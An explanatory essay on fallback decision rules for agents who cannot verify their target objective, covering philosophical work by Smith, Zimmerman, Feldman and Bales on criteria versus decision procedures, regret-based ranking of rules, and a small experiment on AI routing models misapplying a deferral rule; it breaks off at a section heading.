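# Choosing fallback decision rules when the target objective cannot be verified

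## What is a fallback decision rule, and when is one needed?

A fallback decision rule is a rule that an agent follows because it cannot apply the rule it would ideally follow. The agent may want to do the most good, cure a patient or keep prices stable, but be unable to establish which available act would achieve that. Since it must act anyway, it uses a second rule that it can apply and that serves the goal tolerably well. The subject has no literature of its own. Moral philosophers have written about it as a problem for theories of right action, and statisticians and economists as a problem of choice under uncertainty. Some AI researchers have come to it through work on systems that optimize a measurable proxy for what their designers want.

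The standard example is about a doctor. Jill has a patient, John, with a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial, and she has three drugs. Drug B would cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and her evidence leaves the two possibilities equally likely. Without treatment the complaint becomes permanent. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), adapted the case from an article that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, and gave the outcomes these values:

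| Act | State 1: A cures, C kills (probability 0.5) | State 2: C cures, A kills (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone who considers the case thinks that Jill should give drug B. The philosopher Holly Smith describes the agreement as virtually universal, and in *Moral Decision Guides* (2022) she points out that it includes Peter Graham, who holds that obligations depend on the facts and not on anyone's beliefs about them. Yet Jill knows that B is not the best drug, because in each possible state either A or C would do better. The verdict doesn't depend on the exact figures. With these values, Jill would have to be more than 93 percent sure that A was the cure before its expected value (the probability-weighted average of its outcomes) exceeded B's.

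A little notation makes the structure plain. Let $a$ stand for an act, $s$ for a state of the world, meaning one way the unknown facts might turn out, and $v(a,s)$ for the value of doing $a$ in $s$. Jill's *target objective*, the thing she is meant to achieve whether or not anyone can check it, is the best outcome for John. The *ideal rule* for that objective is to choose an act that maximises $v(a,s)$ in the true state: drug A in state 1, drug C in state 2. Jill cannot follow this rule, because she does not know which state is the true one. If she rejects every option that might kill and takes the best of the rest, she is following a *fallback rule*. She is also following one if she works out expected values (40 for B, −25 for A or C) and takes the highest. The *regret* of an act, or its shortfall, is the value of the ideal act in a state minus the value of the act the agent chose:

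$$r(a,s) = \max_{a'} v(a',s) - v(a,s)$$

Here $a'$ ranges over all the available acts. Drug B has a regret of 10 in both states, so Jill knows in advance that if she chooses it, she will do 10 worse than she could have, though she doesn't know which drug would have been best. Drug A has a regret of either 0 or 150, depending on the state.

Regan (1980) described a choice like this before Jackson did, in an endnote to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, with buttons in place of drugs. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each decide whether to push. If both push or both refrain, the result is worth 10 units, and if they differ it is worth 0. Whiff can also override, which guarantees 9. Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, so pushing and not pushing are each worth 5 on average. Regan concluded that Whiff should override, even though this rules out the best possible result. Nobody dies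 in this version and the worst result is zero, so horror at killing a patient cannot be the only reason the middling option appeals. Zimmerman admits, with some embarrassment, that he read Regan's pages long before Jackson's and missed their importance.

### Three ways an objective escapes checking

An objective is *unverifiable* when the agent, or whoever oversees the agent, cannot establish which act meets it before acting, afterwards or both. Jill is missing a fact, and the same problem arises in ordinary life with less at stake. Suppose a traveller must buy a train ticket in the morning without knowing whether her afternoon meeting will overrun. The cheap ticket for the early train is the best buy if the meeting ends on time, and the cheap ticket for the late train is the best buy if it overruns. The flexible ticket costs somewhat more than either, so it is never the best buy, but it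 may still be a sensible choice. By evening she will know which cheap ticket would have been best, and if she makes the trip every week she can use that record to improve her rule.

An agent can also have every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows from them in time. A courier with twenty parcels, a paper map and ten minutes to plan knows all the addresses and roads. He cannot compare the roughly 2.4 quintillion possible orders of delivery by hand, so he always drives to the nearest remaining address. A dispatcher with a computer and a good algorithm could find the shortest route. Whether the objective is out of reach therefore depends on who is pursuing it and what equipment they have.

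Some computations are too large for any equipment to complete by brute force. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells Christopher Cherniak's example of checking a person's beliefs for consistency. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, the number of cases to check has 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a slip, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The large number is 2 to the power of 140, the number of ways to label each belief true or false. Nobody can verify by exhaustive checking that their beliefs are consistent, even though consistency looks like a modest demand.

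The hardest objectives to deal with are those whose success nobody can observe even afterwards. Parents who want to send their daughter to whichever of two schools would suit her better will see how she gets on at the school they choose, but never how she would have got on at the other. Even if she is miserable, the other school might have been worse. Other pupils' results give the parents some evidence, but only about children in general. The parents cannot make the traveller's week-by-week corrections, because no outcome they observe will settle whether they chose correctly. A fallback rule for such an objective needs a justification in advance, from an argument or from similar cases, because its own results cannot show whether it was right.

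These difficulties can occur together, as they do in one of Smith's examples. Katya, a mayor, wants to cut her city's budget in the least damaging way and does not know whether to cut education or public transport. She lacks facts about what each cut would do. Even with those facts, she could not trace all the effects by election day, and after making one cut she will not observe the damage that the other would have done.

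### Keeping the objective while using another rule

If Jill ought to give drug B, which is certainly not the best drug, then perhaps the best outcome was never what she ought to aim at. Zimmerman draws a similar conclusion. He starts from the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, all things considered. What he calls the Objective View says that an agent ought to do whatever is in fact best, which implies that giving B is wrong and that Jill knows it is wrong. But a conscientious doctor would give B. Zimmerman therefore rejects the Objective View in favour of the Prospective View, which says that an agent ought to do what has the best prospects given the evidence available to her. The second rule is then no longer a fallback, because it has replaced the original standard.

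An older line of thought keeps the standard unchanged but separates it from the method of deciding. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), compared ordinary moral rules to the nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea with the calculations already done. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that universal happiness can be the ultimate standard of conduct without being the motive from which people should always act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, stated the distinction in the form philosophers now use. Act-utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no alternative would produce more good, and critics had objected that people could not apply it, or ran into paradoxes when they tried. Bales replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right, which philosophers usually call a *criterion of rightness*, with a procedure for deciding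 what to do, or *decision procedure*. A criterion can be correct even if nobody can use it to reach a decision.

The separation is now common among consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) calls views that build on it, like those of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton, "indirect utilitarianism". Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure that relies mainly on rules.

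Bales's reply protects the criterion but doesn't help Jill, who still has to choose a drug. In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, Smith cites James Hudson's complaint about this problem, which is that a theory requiring people to maximise utility does specify what they should do, but in a form they cannot use. Smith answers both sides with a two-tier theory. The upper tier holds the criterion, and the lower tier holds a ranked set of *decision guides*, her name for fallback rules attached to a moral theory. Her examples range from "Do what will maximize expected value" to doing what one's predecessor in office did in similar circumstances, which may be about all Mayor Katya has to go on. On this view, drug A is objectively right for John and drug B is subjectively right for Jill to give. These judgements do not conflict because they answer different questions.

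A rule is a fallback, then, because of its relation to an objective. Smith illustrates this with two people who both choose the act with the highest expected utility. Liz believes that the right act is the one with the best actual results, and uses expected utility because she considers it the best guide available to her. Ned may believe that having the highest expected utility is itself what makes an act right. Although they make the same calculation, only Liz is using a fallback. She would learn from a reliable report of a past choice's actual outcomes whether she had done the right thing, while Ned would consider the report irrelevant to that question.

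Zimmerman objects to any such division of labour because telling Jill that she ought to give A in one sense and B in another doesn't help her decide what to do. Graham shares the worry but resolves it in the opposite way, by keeping the objective standard as the only moral "ought". He treats the advice to give B as a matter of practical rationality, the same "ought" by which a devil might prefer a plague to an earthquake because it causes more suffering. Smith replies that Jill ought morally to give B even if she does not care about acting morally, so the advice cannot merely be about how to pursue her own goals. Smith seems right about how people ordinarily use "ought", though the dispute matters more for blame than for treatment, since all three philosophers would have her give drug B.

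A stronger reason for keeping the two tiers is that an agent may also lack the information needed to apply Zimmerman's replacement standard, the Prospective View. Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) describes a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments. Any of the three might be followed by a cure, but the patient might instead lose the use of a foot if Harry does nothing, the left hand with one treatment, or the right hand with the other. Harry cannot estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague has told him only that doing nothing does not have the best prospects. Yet the worst outcome of doing nothing is valued at −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the treatments, and Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing. If so, Zimmerman's own reasoning would force him to replace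 the Prospective View with a rule about worst cases, and then to replace that rule with another for someone who knows even less than Harry.

The verdict on Harry is shakier than the verdict on Jill. In a footnote, Smith gives figures the colleague might have had in mind, which put the expected value of doing nothing at −24 and that of one of the treatments at 7. Someone might well think that Harry should trust the colleague and treat. But he would still have to choose between the two treatments without probabilities, and he could not use the Prospective View to do so. Any standard that requires information will sometimes be unusable because the agent lacks it. If we treated each new fallback as the real objective, the doctor's goal would change every time her information got worse, even though worse information only affects how well she can pursue that goal.

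### Error and uncertainty

Jill knows that she does not know which drug is best, but many bad decisions come from people who think they do know. Smith's *Subjective Rightness* gives the example of Tom, a security guard in a skyscraper that has been hit by an aeroplane. Tom believes that the lifts are about to stop working, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. This takes too long, and everyone dies when the building collapses. Tom is in *error* because he has a false belief about which act is best, while Jill is in a state of *uncertainty* because she has no settled belief about it.

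The difference determines whether an agent looks for a fallback at all. As far as Tom can tell, he has applied the ideal rule and found the best way out, so he has no reason to look for another rule. Had he been unsure about the lifts, he might have remembered the notices in many buildings that tell people to take the stairs in a fire. Those notices are a fallback rule for people who cannot judge the state of the lifts. In this building, following the notice would have led to the same deaths, so a fallback can be reasonable to follow and still fail badly in a particular situation.

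Confidence is also a poor measure of how much an agent knows. Zimmerman distinguishes doxastic uncertainty, which is a lack of full confidence in a proposition, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of justification for full confidence. An overconfident doctor has the second without the first. In another version of the drug case, Zimmerman supposes that one drug would in fact be best for John, that Jill believes a different one would be, and that the evidence available to her favours a third. If Jill uses a fallback only when she feels unsure, she may never use one here, although a careful look at her evidence would give her reason to.

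Someone who designs rules for other people can allow for this. A hospital that expects its doctors to be confidently wrong from time to time can require a second signature for every dangerous drug, however sure the prescriber feels. This causes needless delay whenever the prescriber is right. It also protects patients only partially, because the fallback is as prone to error as the original judgement. The second doctor may share the first one's false belief, just as Jill, having sensibly decided to avoid any drug that might kill, could be mistaken about which drug is the safe one.

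## What makes a rule usable?

An agent can use a rule only if she can get from it to a particular act. Philosophers often complain that a moral theory is unusable without explaining what they mean, and Holly Smith tries to explain this in *Making Morality Work* (2018). She defines usability for a particular agent, principle and moment of decision. For example, a passer-by may be unable to use a rule that a cardiologist can use, but may become able to use it after a phone call.

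### From a rule to an act

Smith's basic notion is usability in the *core* sense, which means roughly that the agent would derive a choice from the principle if she wanted to. Graham (2019), in his review of *Making Morality Work*, quotes the full definition. Slightly simplified, it has four clauses:

- (A) There is some feature F such that the principle prescribes acts that have F, because they have it.
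- (B) The agent believes of some kind of act that she could perform it.
- (C) She believes that if she performed it, it would have F.
- (D) If she believed that the principle prescribes acts with F, and wanted above all to derive a prescription from it, her beliefs and this desire would lead her to derive a prescription for that act.

Suppose the principle is that employees should carry out their job responsibilities. Sally believes that opening the safe is one of her responsibilities and that she can open it. If she wanted guidance, she would conclude that she should open the safe, so she can use the principle. Molly has the same job but no idea what it involves. She can still conclude that she should carry out her job responsibilities, but she can't work out from this what to do. Bales noticed this problem in 1971. Someone who knows nothing about the consequences of her options can still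 conclude from act-utilitarianism that she should perform whichever act would maximise utility, but she lacks what Bales called "an immediately helpful description" of that act.

Clause (B) excludes Molly because Smith uses "could perform" in an epistemic sense. She defines this sense in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, basing her definition on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's. A person can do something in this sense only if she correctly believes, of some movement she can make, that making it would amount to doing the thing. Suppose Alan stands in front of a light switch without realising that it controls the light. He is physically able to turn on the light, but not in the epistemic sense. Jill is in the same position, because the drug that would cure John is within her reach but she does not know which bottle to pick up.

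Clause (D) concerns what the agent would conclude if she wanted guidance, so she need not care about the principle, obey it or even have heard of it. Smith compares her to a hotel guest who knows how to iron and can, in one sense, use the iron in her wardrobe although she has not discovered it. But the agent must already hold the beliefs in (B) and (C) when she decides. Smith considered counting beliefs that the agent would form after a few minutes' thought, but decided against it because people have to make many moral decisions on the spot.

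The conditions so far don't require the beliefs to be true. Polly, a third employee, wrongly thinks that dialling 60–89–35 will open the safe. She can use the principle in the core sense, because she derives a choice from it, but carrying out that choice will not open the safe. The *extended* sense also requires the beliefs in (B) and (C) to be true, so that the agent can perform the act and the principle does prescribe it. Tom, the guard who sent the office workers down the stairs, could use the rule "get everyone out alive" only in the core sense.

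The beliefs must also be full beliefs. An employee who is only fairly confident that opening the safe is her job cannot use the principle about job responsibilities. Smith calls this implication "perhaps startling" but accepts it. The employee can instead use a principle such as "do what is highly likely to carry out your job responsibilities". Uncertainty therefore removes both kinds of usability, including the core usability that remains when a belief is mistaken.

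This strictness matters less in practice than it seems to. If Jill became 99 percent sure that drug A was the cure, she still could not use the rule "give the best drug". But drug A would then have an expected value of 48.5, against 40 for drug B, so if she maximised expected value, she would give the drug she thought was best.

### Using a rule through a guide

With even odds, Jill cannot apply the ideal rule directly, but she can apply it *indirectly*. Smith defined indirect use in 2022, simplifying a definition from her book. An agent who is uncertain which act a principle P prescribes can still use P indirectly if she meets three conditions. First, there is an act she believes she could perform. Second, she believes that the highest-ranked decision guide she can use, relative to P, recommends this act. Third, if she wanted guidance from P, these beliefs would lead her to conclude that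 the act is subjectively obligatory, or at least subjectively right, relative to P.

The second condition distinguishes Liz from Ned. Both calculate expected utility, but only Liz uses it as a guide to act-utilitarianism. Mayor Katya's motive is harder to tell from outside. She knows that her predecessor cut public transport and was re-elected, so she decides to cut it too. "Do what your predecessor did" could serve either ethical egoism, the theory that each person morally ought to promote her own good, or ordinary career prudence. Which one she is applying depends on why she trusts the guide.

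Smith's definition of following a rule of thumb is demanding because it requires a person to believe that the rule ranks highest among the guides they could use. A nurse who uses a dosage chart because the hospital issued it may never have compared it with any other guide. Unless she believes the chart ranks highest, she does not meet the definition, even if she follows the chart for the patient's sake. The definition therefore fits people who choose a fallback better than people who only carry it out.

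A guide must also give the right kind of recommendation. Smith imagines a painter, Raul, who wants to choose between orange and blue on aesthetic grounds. If he follows a guide that makes the choice with the highest expected aesthetic value *financially* mandatory, he is making a mistake, even though he is calculating the right quantity. Likewise, the guides attached to a moral theory must give moral recommendations.

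This bears on Smith's dispute with Graham over whether the advice to give drug B is moral or merely rational. In later work, Graham tied the advice to the goals of a morally conscientious person instead of Jill's own. Smith answers that this smuggles a moral ideal into the notion of rationality, because one could choose many other ideals, such as perfect financial or athletic success, and only the moral one yields the verdict about Jill. Graham also rejects a second moral "ought" because an agent with two conflicting "oughts" cannot decide. Smith replies that Graham's own objective and subjective pragmatic "oughts" can conflict in the same way.

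Smith has the stronger argument in this exchange, but she concedes that guides for different purposes may share a template. "Do what is most likely to be best" could serve morality, law or etiquette, and she allows that such templates might be called principles of rational decision-making. So moral agents can borrow the form of a rule from statistics or economics, provided that they supply the values and treat the recommendation as a moral one.

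### Must a correct theory be usable?

These definitions stem from what Smith calls the *Usability Demand*, the requirement that an acceptable moral theory be usable by every agent on every occasion for decision. The weak version requires core usability and the strong version extended usability. Smith distinguishes four reasons for the demand. Some philosophers hold that guiding action is part of the concept of morality. Others argue from justice that if only well-informed people could use the true theory, only they could live a successful moral life. The other two reasons concern results. People can improve social welfare by adopting a moral code only if they can use it, and they can produce the pattern of actions that is best according to a theory only if they can apply the theory.

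In his review *Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work*, Rosenqvist summarises the three responses that Smith considers. The *pragmatic* response treats usability as a test of whether a theory is true, so it changes the theory until people can use it. The *austere* response rejects the test. If people cannot apply the correct theory, Smith writes, "that is a defect in us, not a defect in the theory". The *hybrid* response also keeps the criterion of rightness unchanged, but adds decision guides.

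Smith prefers the austere response to the problem of error. The pragmatic response would have to produce a theory that nobody could misapply, and she argues that no plausible theory meets this standard. She also considers codes that make a person's duties depend on her beliefs, and devotes a chapter to the trouble they have with the duty to gather information before acting. The hybrid response fails because people can rarely tell which guides would best make up for their errors. Tom, for example, had no reason to look for a guide that would correct his belief about the lifts.

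The austere response satisfies the two theoretical reasons for the demand. A person in error can still use the theory in the core sense, and if ignorance is an excuse, she can still live a blameless life. The response does not improve social welfare or the pattern of actions, but Smith does not count this against it, because the other responses cannot ensure these improvements either. That is a reasonable way to choose between theories of rightness, though anyone who cares mostly about results still has a reason to reduce errors.

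An uncertain agent cannot use the theory even in the core sense, so Smith adds guides for uncertain agents. She requires that whenever an agent has to make a decision, there is an appropriate guide the agent can use directly. She argues that no single guide can meet this requirement, so her lower tier holds several.

Rosenqvist thinks she has overlooked a mixture of the austere and pragmatic responses. On this view, a theory that cannot guide action may still be true, but it is worse for being less useful or important. He compares it to Newton's law of gravitation, which is false but still a good theory in some respects because it is so useful. He does not commit himself to the view. The comparison suits fallback rules, since an engineer uses Newton's law much as Liz uses expected utility, knowing that it is not the final account. But the mixed response only grades theories and doesn't supply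 the second rule that Jill needs.

He also questions Smith's appeal to autonomy, which she defines as the ability to turn one's values into a choice. He argues that few people, even among utilitarians, have values that match utilitarianism, so being unable to use a utilitarian theory does not stop them from acting on their values. This objection limits Smith's argument but does not defeat it, because an agent who has accepted an objective, whether from conviction or as part of a job, loses something if she cannot use it to make a choice.

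Graham would also extend the austere response to uncertainty, and he offers a counterexample to the requirement of full belief. Suppose all he knows about a button is that pressing it has a 50 percent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50 percent chance of having no effect. If he comes to believe that he ought to maximise utility, and presses the button for that reason, he has surely used the theory to decide.

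He has, but the case is unusually easy. Pressing yields either a gain of $u$ or 0, depending on the state, and not pressing yields 0 in both states, so pressing has zero regret in either. Anyone who knows this can be certain that no alternative would do better than pressing, which is all act-utilitarianism requires for the act to be right. They are uncertain only about whether not pressing would be equally good. Smith counts permissions as prescriptions, so she could agree that the theory is usable here and still require full belief.

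If the button might also do harm, neither pressing it nor leaving it alone is sure to be best, so an instruction to maximise actual utility no longer settles whether to press. Jill faces this harder kind of choice. To explain why she should give drug B, Graham adds that killing John would be a more serious wrong than curing him only partially, and uses decision theory to weigh the risk. He needs a second rule as much as Smith does, but unlike her, he keeps it outside the moral theory.

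### Expected utility is hard to use as well

The usual choice for this second rule is to maximise expected utility. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that anyone who gives up on actual utility because it is impractical should not turn to expected utility, which needs more information. Take an act $a$ with possible outcomes $O_1, \dots, O_n$. Its expected utility is

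$$EU(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V(O_i)\,\Pr(O_i \mid a)$$

where $V(O_i)$ is the value of an outcome and $\Pr(O_i \mid a)$ is its probability, on the agent's evidence, if she does $a$. Feldman turns the formula into a procedure of nine steps. The agent lists her alternatives, then lists the possible outcomes of the first one and writes down a value and a probability for each. She multiplies each pair and adds up the products. She repeats this for every other alternative, identifies the acts with the highest total and performs one of them.

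Feldman then imagines a real Dr Jill trying to follow the procedure. She has far more than four options, since he found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on a website for the United States, and she could prescribe any of them in different doses or combinations. He estimates well over a million alternatives, which is cautious, because 24,000 drugs make about 288 million pairs. He defines an outcome as a complete way the world might go after the act, and he thinks each alternative has at least thousands that Jill cannot exclude. Even with only a million alternatives and a thousand outcomes for each, she would have to write down a billion values and a billion probabilities. At one number a second, that would take more than sixty years.

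Jill lacks the necessary numbers as well as the time. In one of Feldman's outcomes, the patient takes a painkiller, feels better and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. If the value of this outcome is an objective matter, Jill does not know it. If it is just how good she now thinks the outcome would be, there is probably no such number, because she has never thought about it. Her evidence may also support an exact probability for the outcome, but she cannot work it out, and she has no personal estimate for events she has never considered.

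Even an agent with good figures can get the wrong answer. Feldman describes a careful doctor who looks up the values and probabilities in his manuals and checks his sums twice. But a burst of solar radiation has disturbed his calculator, so he picks the treatment with the lower expected utility. In Smith's terms, he can use the expected-utility rule in the core sense but not in the extended sense. Replacing the ideal rule with the expected-utility rule has not protected him from error.

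Some defenders of expected utility accept that exact calculation is usually impossible. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that people must then use imprecise methods and may sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that if guessing is acceptable, a defender of actual utility could say that people may as well guess which act would actually be best. This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument. If Jill guesses which drug is actually best, she will choose A or C, because she knows that it is not B. If she roughly estimates expected utility, she will choose B, because her estimate takes account of the chance of killing John.

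Feldman's count shows that people can use only a much reduced version of the formula. They can estimate the expected utility of a few salient acts over a few salient outcomes, but the formula does not determine which acts and outcomes to include. A doctor might take the acts from her hospital's list of approved drugs and the outcomes from published rates of side effects. Her choice then depends on those sources as much as on the arithmetic. Feldman accepts this kind of calculation when there are few options, available data and enough time. Otherwise, he suggests asking an expert, following conventional morality or flipping a coin, and he doubts that any one procedure suits every case.

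Normal people lack the information to choose acts by applying utilitarianism directly, which Feldman's later paper *True and Useful* calls the *implementability problem*. In *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012), Richard Chappell endorses Feldman's suggestion that the problem affects any moral theory that gives weight to facts an agent may not know. For example, a judge who accepts an absolute duty not to convict the innocent still has to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

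One reply is to write a rule so simple that almost anyone could follow it, however confused. Chappell calls this the "instruction manual" approach in *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012). Such a rule can use only information that everyone has, so it ignores what better-informed people know. The stair notice gives the same instruction to a visitor and to an engineer who knows the lifts are safe.

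### Limits of measurement and computation

Smith lists computational constraints as a separate impediment to using a rule, alongside error, ignorance and uncertainty. The courier with twenty parcels fails clause (C) because there is no particular route he believes is the shortest. Memory limits people too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggesting as few as four. A nurse who must weigh ten factors in her head will probably lose track of some, though a written scorecard would help.

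A rule is *implementable* if it is usable and also fits the limits of measurement, computation and incentives under which it operates. Incentives matter when the people who apply a rule or supply its information could gain by cheating. Measurement can fail because of the rule itself. Some critics of utilitarianism claim that comparing utility between people is meaningless, and if they are right, no instrument could supply the figures. *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* also gives a more ordinary example, a policy of hiring the candidate who is better qualified than every other applicant. If two candidates tie for first place, the employer cannot comply unless the policy has a tie-breaking clause, however well she has measured their qualifications.

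A decision rule can be easy to write down but hard to compute. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes a planner who does not know the true state. She might maximise average welfare using subjective probabilities, maximise welfare in the worst state, or minimise her maximum regret, the largest regret she could incur in any state. It is often difficult even to find the dominated acts, meaning those for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Analysts therefore commonly optimise over all feasible acts without first removing the dominated ones.

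A planner who has data needs a rule that assigns an act to every result she might observe, and the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of possible results. Suppose a hospital will choose between two treatments after a trial in which each of ten patients either recovers or does not. The trial has 1,024 possible sequences of results, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. To find the rule with the smallest maximum regret by direct comparison, the hospital would have to calculate the average performance of every rule in every state it considers possible. If the order of the patients does not matter, the hospital can look only at the number of recoveries, which leaves 11 possible results and 2,048 rules. A laptop could compare that many.

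Not every problem simplifies this way, and Manski names better computation as the main task in applying the theory. A planner cannot follow a criterion if she cannot compute what it recommends for her problem, though Manski does not claim that any of the three criteria is impossible to implement in general. Many economists instead estimate a model and choose the act that would be best if the estimate were exact, which Manski calls *as-if optimisation*.

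### A test with the inputs supplied

An experiment from October 2026 isolates the step from inputs to choice. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, studied typed decision models, which are AI models that pick an option from a fixed list instead of writing free text. Software developers use them for tasks such as routing customer requests. In one experiment, the models had to choose between "Fast", which meant handling a question directly, and "Defer", which meant passing it to a slower, more capable model. Each request supplied the expected quality of the two answers, $q_{\text{fast}}$ and $q_{\text{slow}}$, the extra cost $c$ of the slower one, and a weight $\lambda$ on that cost. The correct choice was to defer exactly when

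$$q_{\text{slow}} - \lambda c > q_{\text{fast}}$$

The researchers ran 128 questions through four open models of about 4 billion parameters each. For every question, they used one weight that made Fast correct and another that made Defer correct. They worded the rule in two logically equivalent ways. The first compared the gain in quality with the weighted cost. The second told the model to defer unless the fast answer had at least as much utility as the slow one after the cost. Each cell in the table gives the number of correct choices out of 128, first for the gain wording and then for the utility wording.

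| Model | Fast was correct | Defer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | 125 / 68 | 3 / 29 |
| Kev | 105 / 109 | 14 / 9 |
| SemIf | 128 / 128 | 0 / 0 |
| JevK5 | 128 / 128 | 0 / 0 |

No model made both correct choices for any question under either wording. Whenever a model correctly deferred on a question, it also deferred on that question when the weight made Fast correct. Changing the wording altered 57 of Intern's 128 choices when Fast was correct and 26 when Defer was correct. For Kev, it altered 12 and 11. SemIf and JevK5 were perfectly consistent, but only because they always chose Fast.

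In one example, the question was how many James Bond novels there are. The fast answer had an expected quality of 0.80. The slow one had an expected quality of 0.95 and a cost of 0.20, weighted by 0.50, so it was worth 0.85 after the cost. Kev should have deferred, but under the gain wording it chose Fast. When the researchers supplied the two calculated utilities, Kev chose correctly in this example, and both Kev and JevK5 got every pair of choices right. SemIf still got fewer than half of its pairs right. All four models made some errors even when the prompt stated whether the condition for deferring held and which action followed.

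The design made the choices close, since the two utilities differed by only 0.025 or 0.05. The quality figures were hypothetical and unrelated to the question's difficulty. The result covers four small models built for quick classification, and larger models that can work through the arithmetic might do much better. Kev and JevK5, at least, needed the calculation done for them, and a developer can do that in ordinary code before calling the model. The same code could also compare the two utilities and make the choice without the model.

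## How are fallback rules ranked against the ideal?

Jill can use several rules, and they lead to different treatments. She could reject every drug that might kill and choose the best of the rest. She could insist on a drug that might cure John completely, or follow an old maxim and leave minor complaints alone. Choosing between these rules requires comparing them with the ideal rule, even though nobody can follow that rule at the time. There are several ways to measure how close a rule comes to the ideal, and they don't always rank the rules the same way.

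### Matching acts and matching results

The *agreement rate* is the probability that a rule picks an act the ideal rule would also pick. It depends on which act is best in each state, but not on how much better it is. *Expected regret* is the average shortfall, where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$:

$$\bar{r}(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, r(a,s)$$

*Maximum regret* is the largest shortfall from the ideal in any possible state, and an agent can calculate it without probabilities. The *value ratio* is the expected value of the chosen act divided by the expected value of always choosing the ideal act. Each of Jill's rules leads to the same act in both states, so scoring an act also scores any rule that leads to it.

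| Act | Agreement rate | Expected regret | Maximum regret | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A or drug C | 0.5 | 75 | 150 | −0.5 |
| Drug B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| No treatment | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Drugs A and C are each the ideal choice half the time, and drug B never is. Yet B's result is always within 10 of the ideal, while A and C each fall short by 75 on average. Choosing the ideal act as often as possible is therefore a different aim from getting close to the ideal result. If Jill pursued only the first aim, she would have to give John a drug that is as likely to kill him as to cure him.

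Expected regret is closely related to expected value. Writing out the definition of regret gives

$$\bar{r}(a) = \sum_s p(s)\max_{a'} v(a',s) \;-\; \sum_s p(s)\,v(a,s)$$

The first sum is what an agent would achieve on average if she always knew the true state. It is the same for every act, and for Jill it is 50. The second sum is the act's expected value. The act with the lowest expected regret is therefore always the act with the highest expected value. That lowest expected regret is also how much the agent loses on average by not knowing the true state. A test that always identified the cure would raise the expected value of John's treatment from 40 to 50, so Jill should not accept more than 10 units of harm, from delay or side effects, to get one.

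The value ratio is easy to read, but it depends on where zero is set. Zimmerman sets the value of no treatment at 0, which is only a convention. If he had added 100 to every figure, the regrets would be the same, but drug A's ratio would be 0.5 instead of −0.5. The ratio makes sense only when zero has a meaning, as it does for lives saved. Even then, the ratio and regret can rank plans differently. Suppose a large flood would threaten 1,000 people and a small one would threaten ten. One plan would save 900 people in the large flood and all ten in the small one. Another would save all 1,000 in the large flood but only one in the small one. The first plan has a maximum regret of 100 people, against nine for the second, but it always saves at least 90 percent of those at risk, while the second could save only 10 percent. People who want to save lives have more reason to use regret. A courier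 company that tests route-planning rules in towns of different sizes might prefer the ratio, since "within 10 percent of the shortest route" means much the same in each town.

The agreement rate is a good guide to results when every mistake is about equally bad. If a wrong choice always loses an amount $k$, expected regret is $k$ times the probability of disagreement, so agreement rate and expected regret rank rules identically. For example, a contestant guessing which of three boxes contains a prize loses the same prize whichever wrong box they pick. The agreement rate is also useful when people can tell which act was best but not by how much.

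Some objectives only forbid acts and set no quantity to maximise. A rule then agrees with the ideal whenever it picks an act that the ideal permits. If Jill's only duty were never to kill a patient, drug B and no treatment would both have an agreement rate of 1, while A and C would still have 0.5. Ranking by agreement would now put B, the safe drug, above A and C, but level with leaving John untreated.

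Prohibitions become harder to handle when no act is completely safe. Smith gives a sample guide for a theory that forbids killing innocent people. Under this guide, if an agent is unsure whether an act would kill an innocent person, it is wrong for her to do it if she thinks the probability is above 0.001. Smith uses the number only as an illustration and doesn't defend it. If we scored the guide by how often its verdicts matched the facts, it would do badly, because it forbids every act with a 1 percent chance of killing, and 99 out of 100 of these acts would kill nobody. Few people would want to live under a guide that forbade only acts more likely than not to kill, even though its verdicts would match the facts more often.

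Anyone who prefers the stricter guide must think that a killing is much worse than a needless refusal. A threshold of 0.001 is the break-even point for someone who considers it 999 times as bad. Choosing a threshold therefore introduces a quantity to maximise into a theory that began without one. An absolutist, who thinks that no number of needless refusals could outweigh a killing, seems to need a threshold of zero, which would forbid driving a car. Thresholds also handle repeated risks badly. If twenty acts each have a 0.0001 chance of killing someone, the guide permits each one on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 0.002, twice the limit. Smith cites an argument by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith that absolutist theories cannot give a workable account of what to do under uncertainty. A theory that assigns finite weights to its prohibitions can at least compare these risks.

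### Why no single guide is enough

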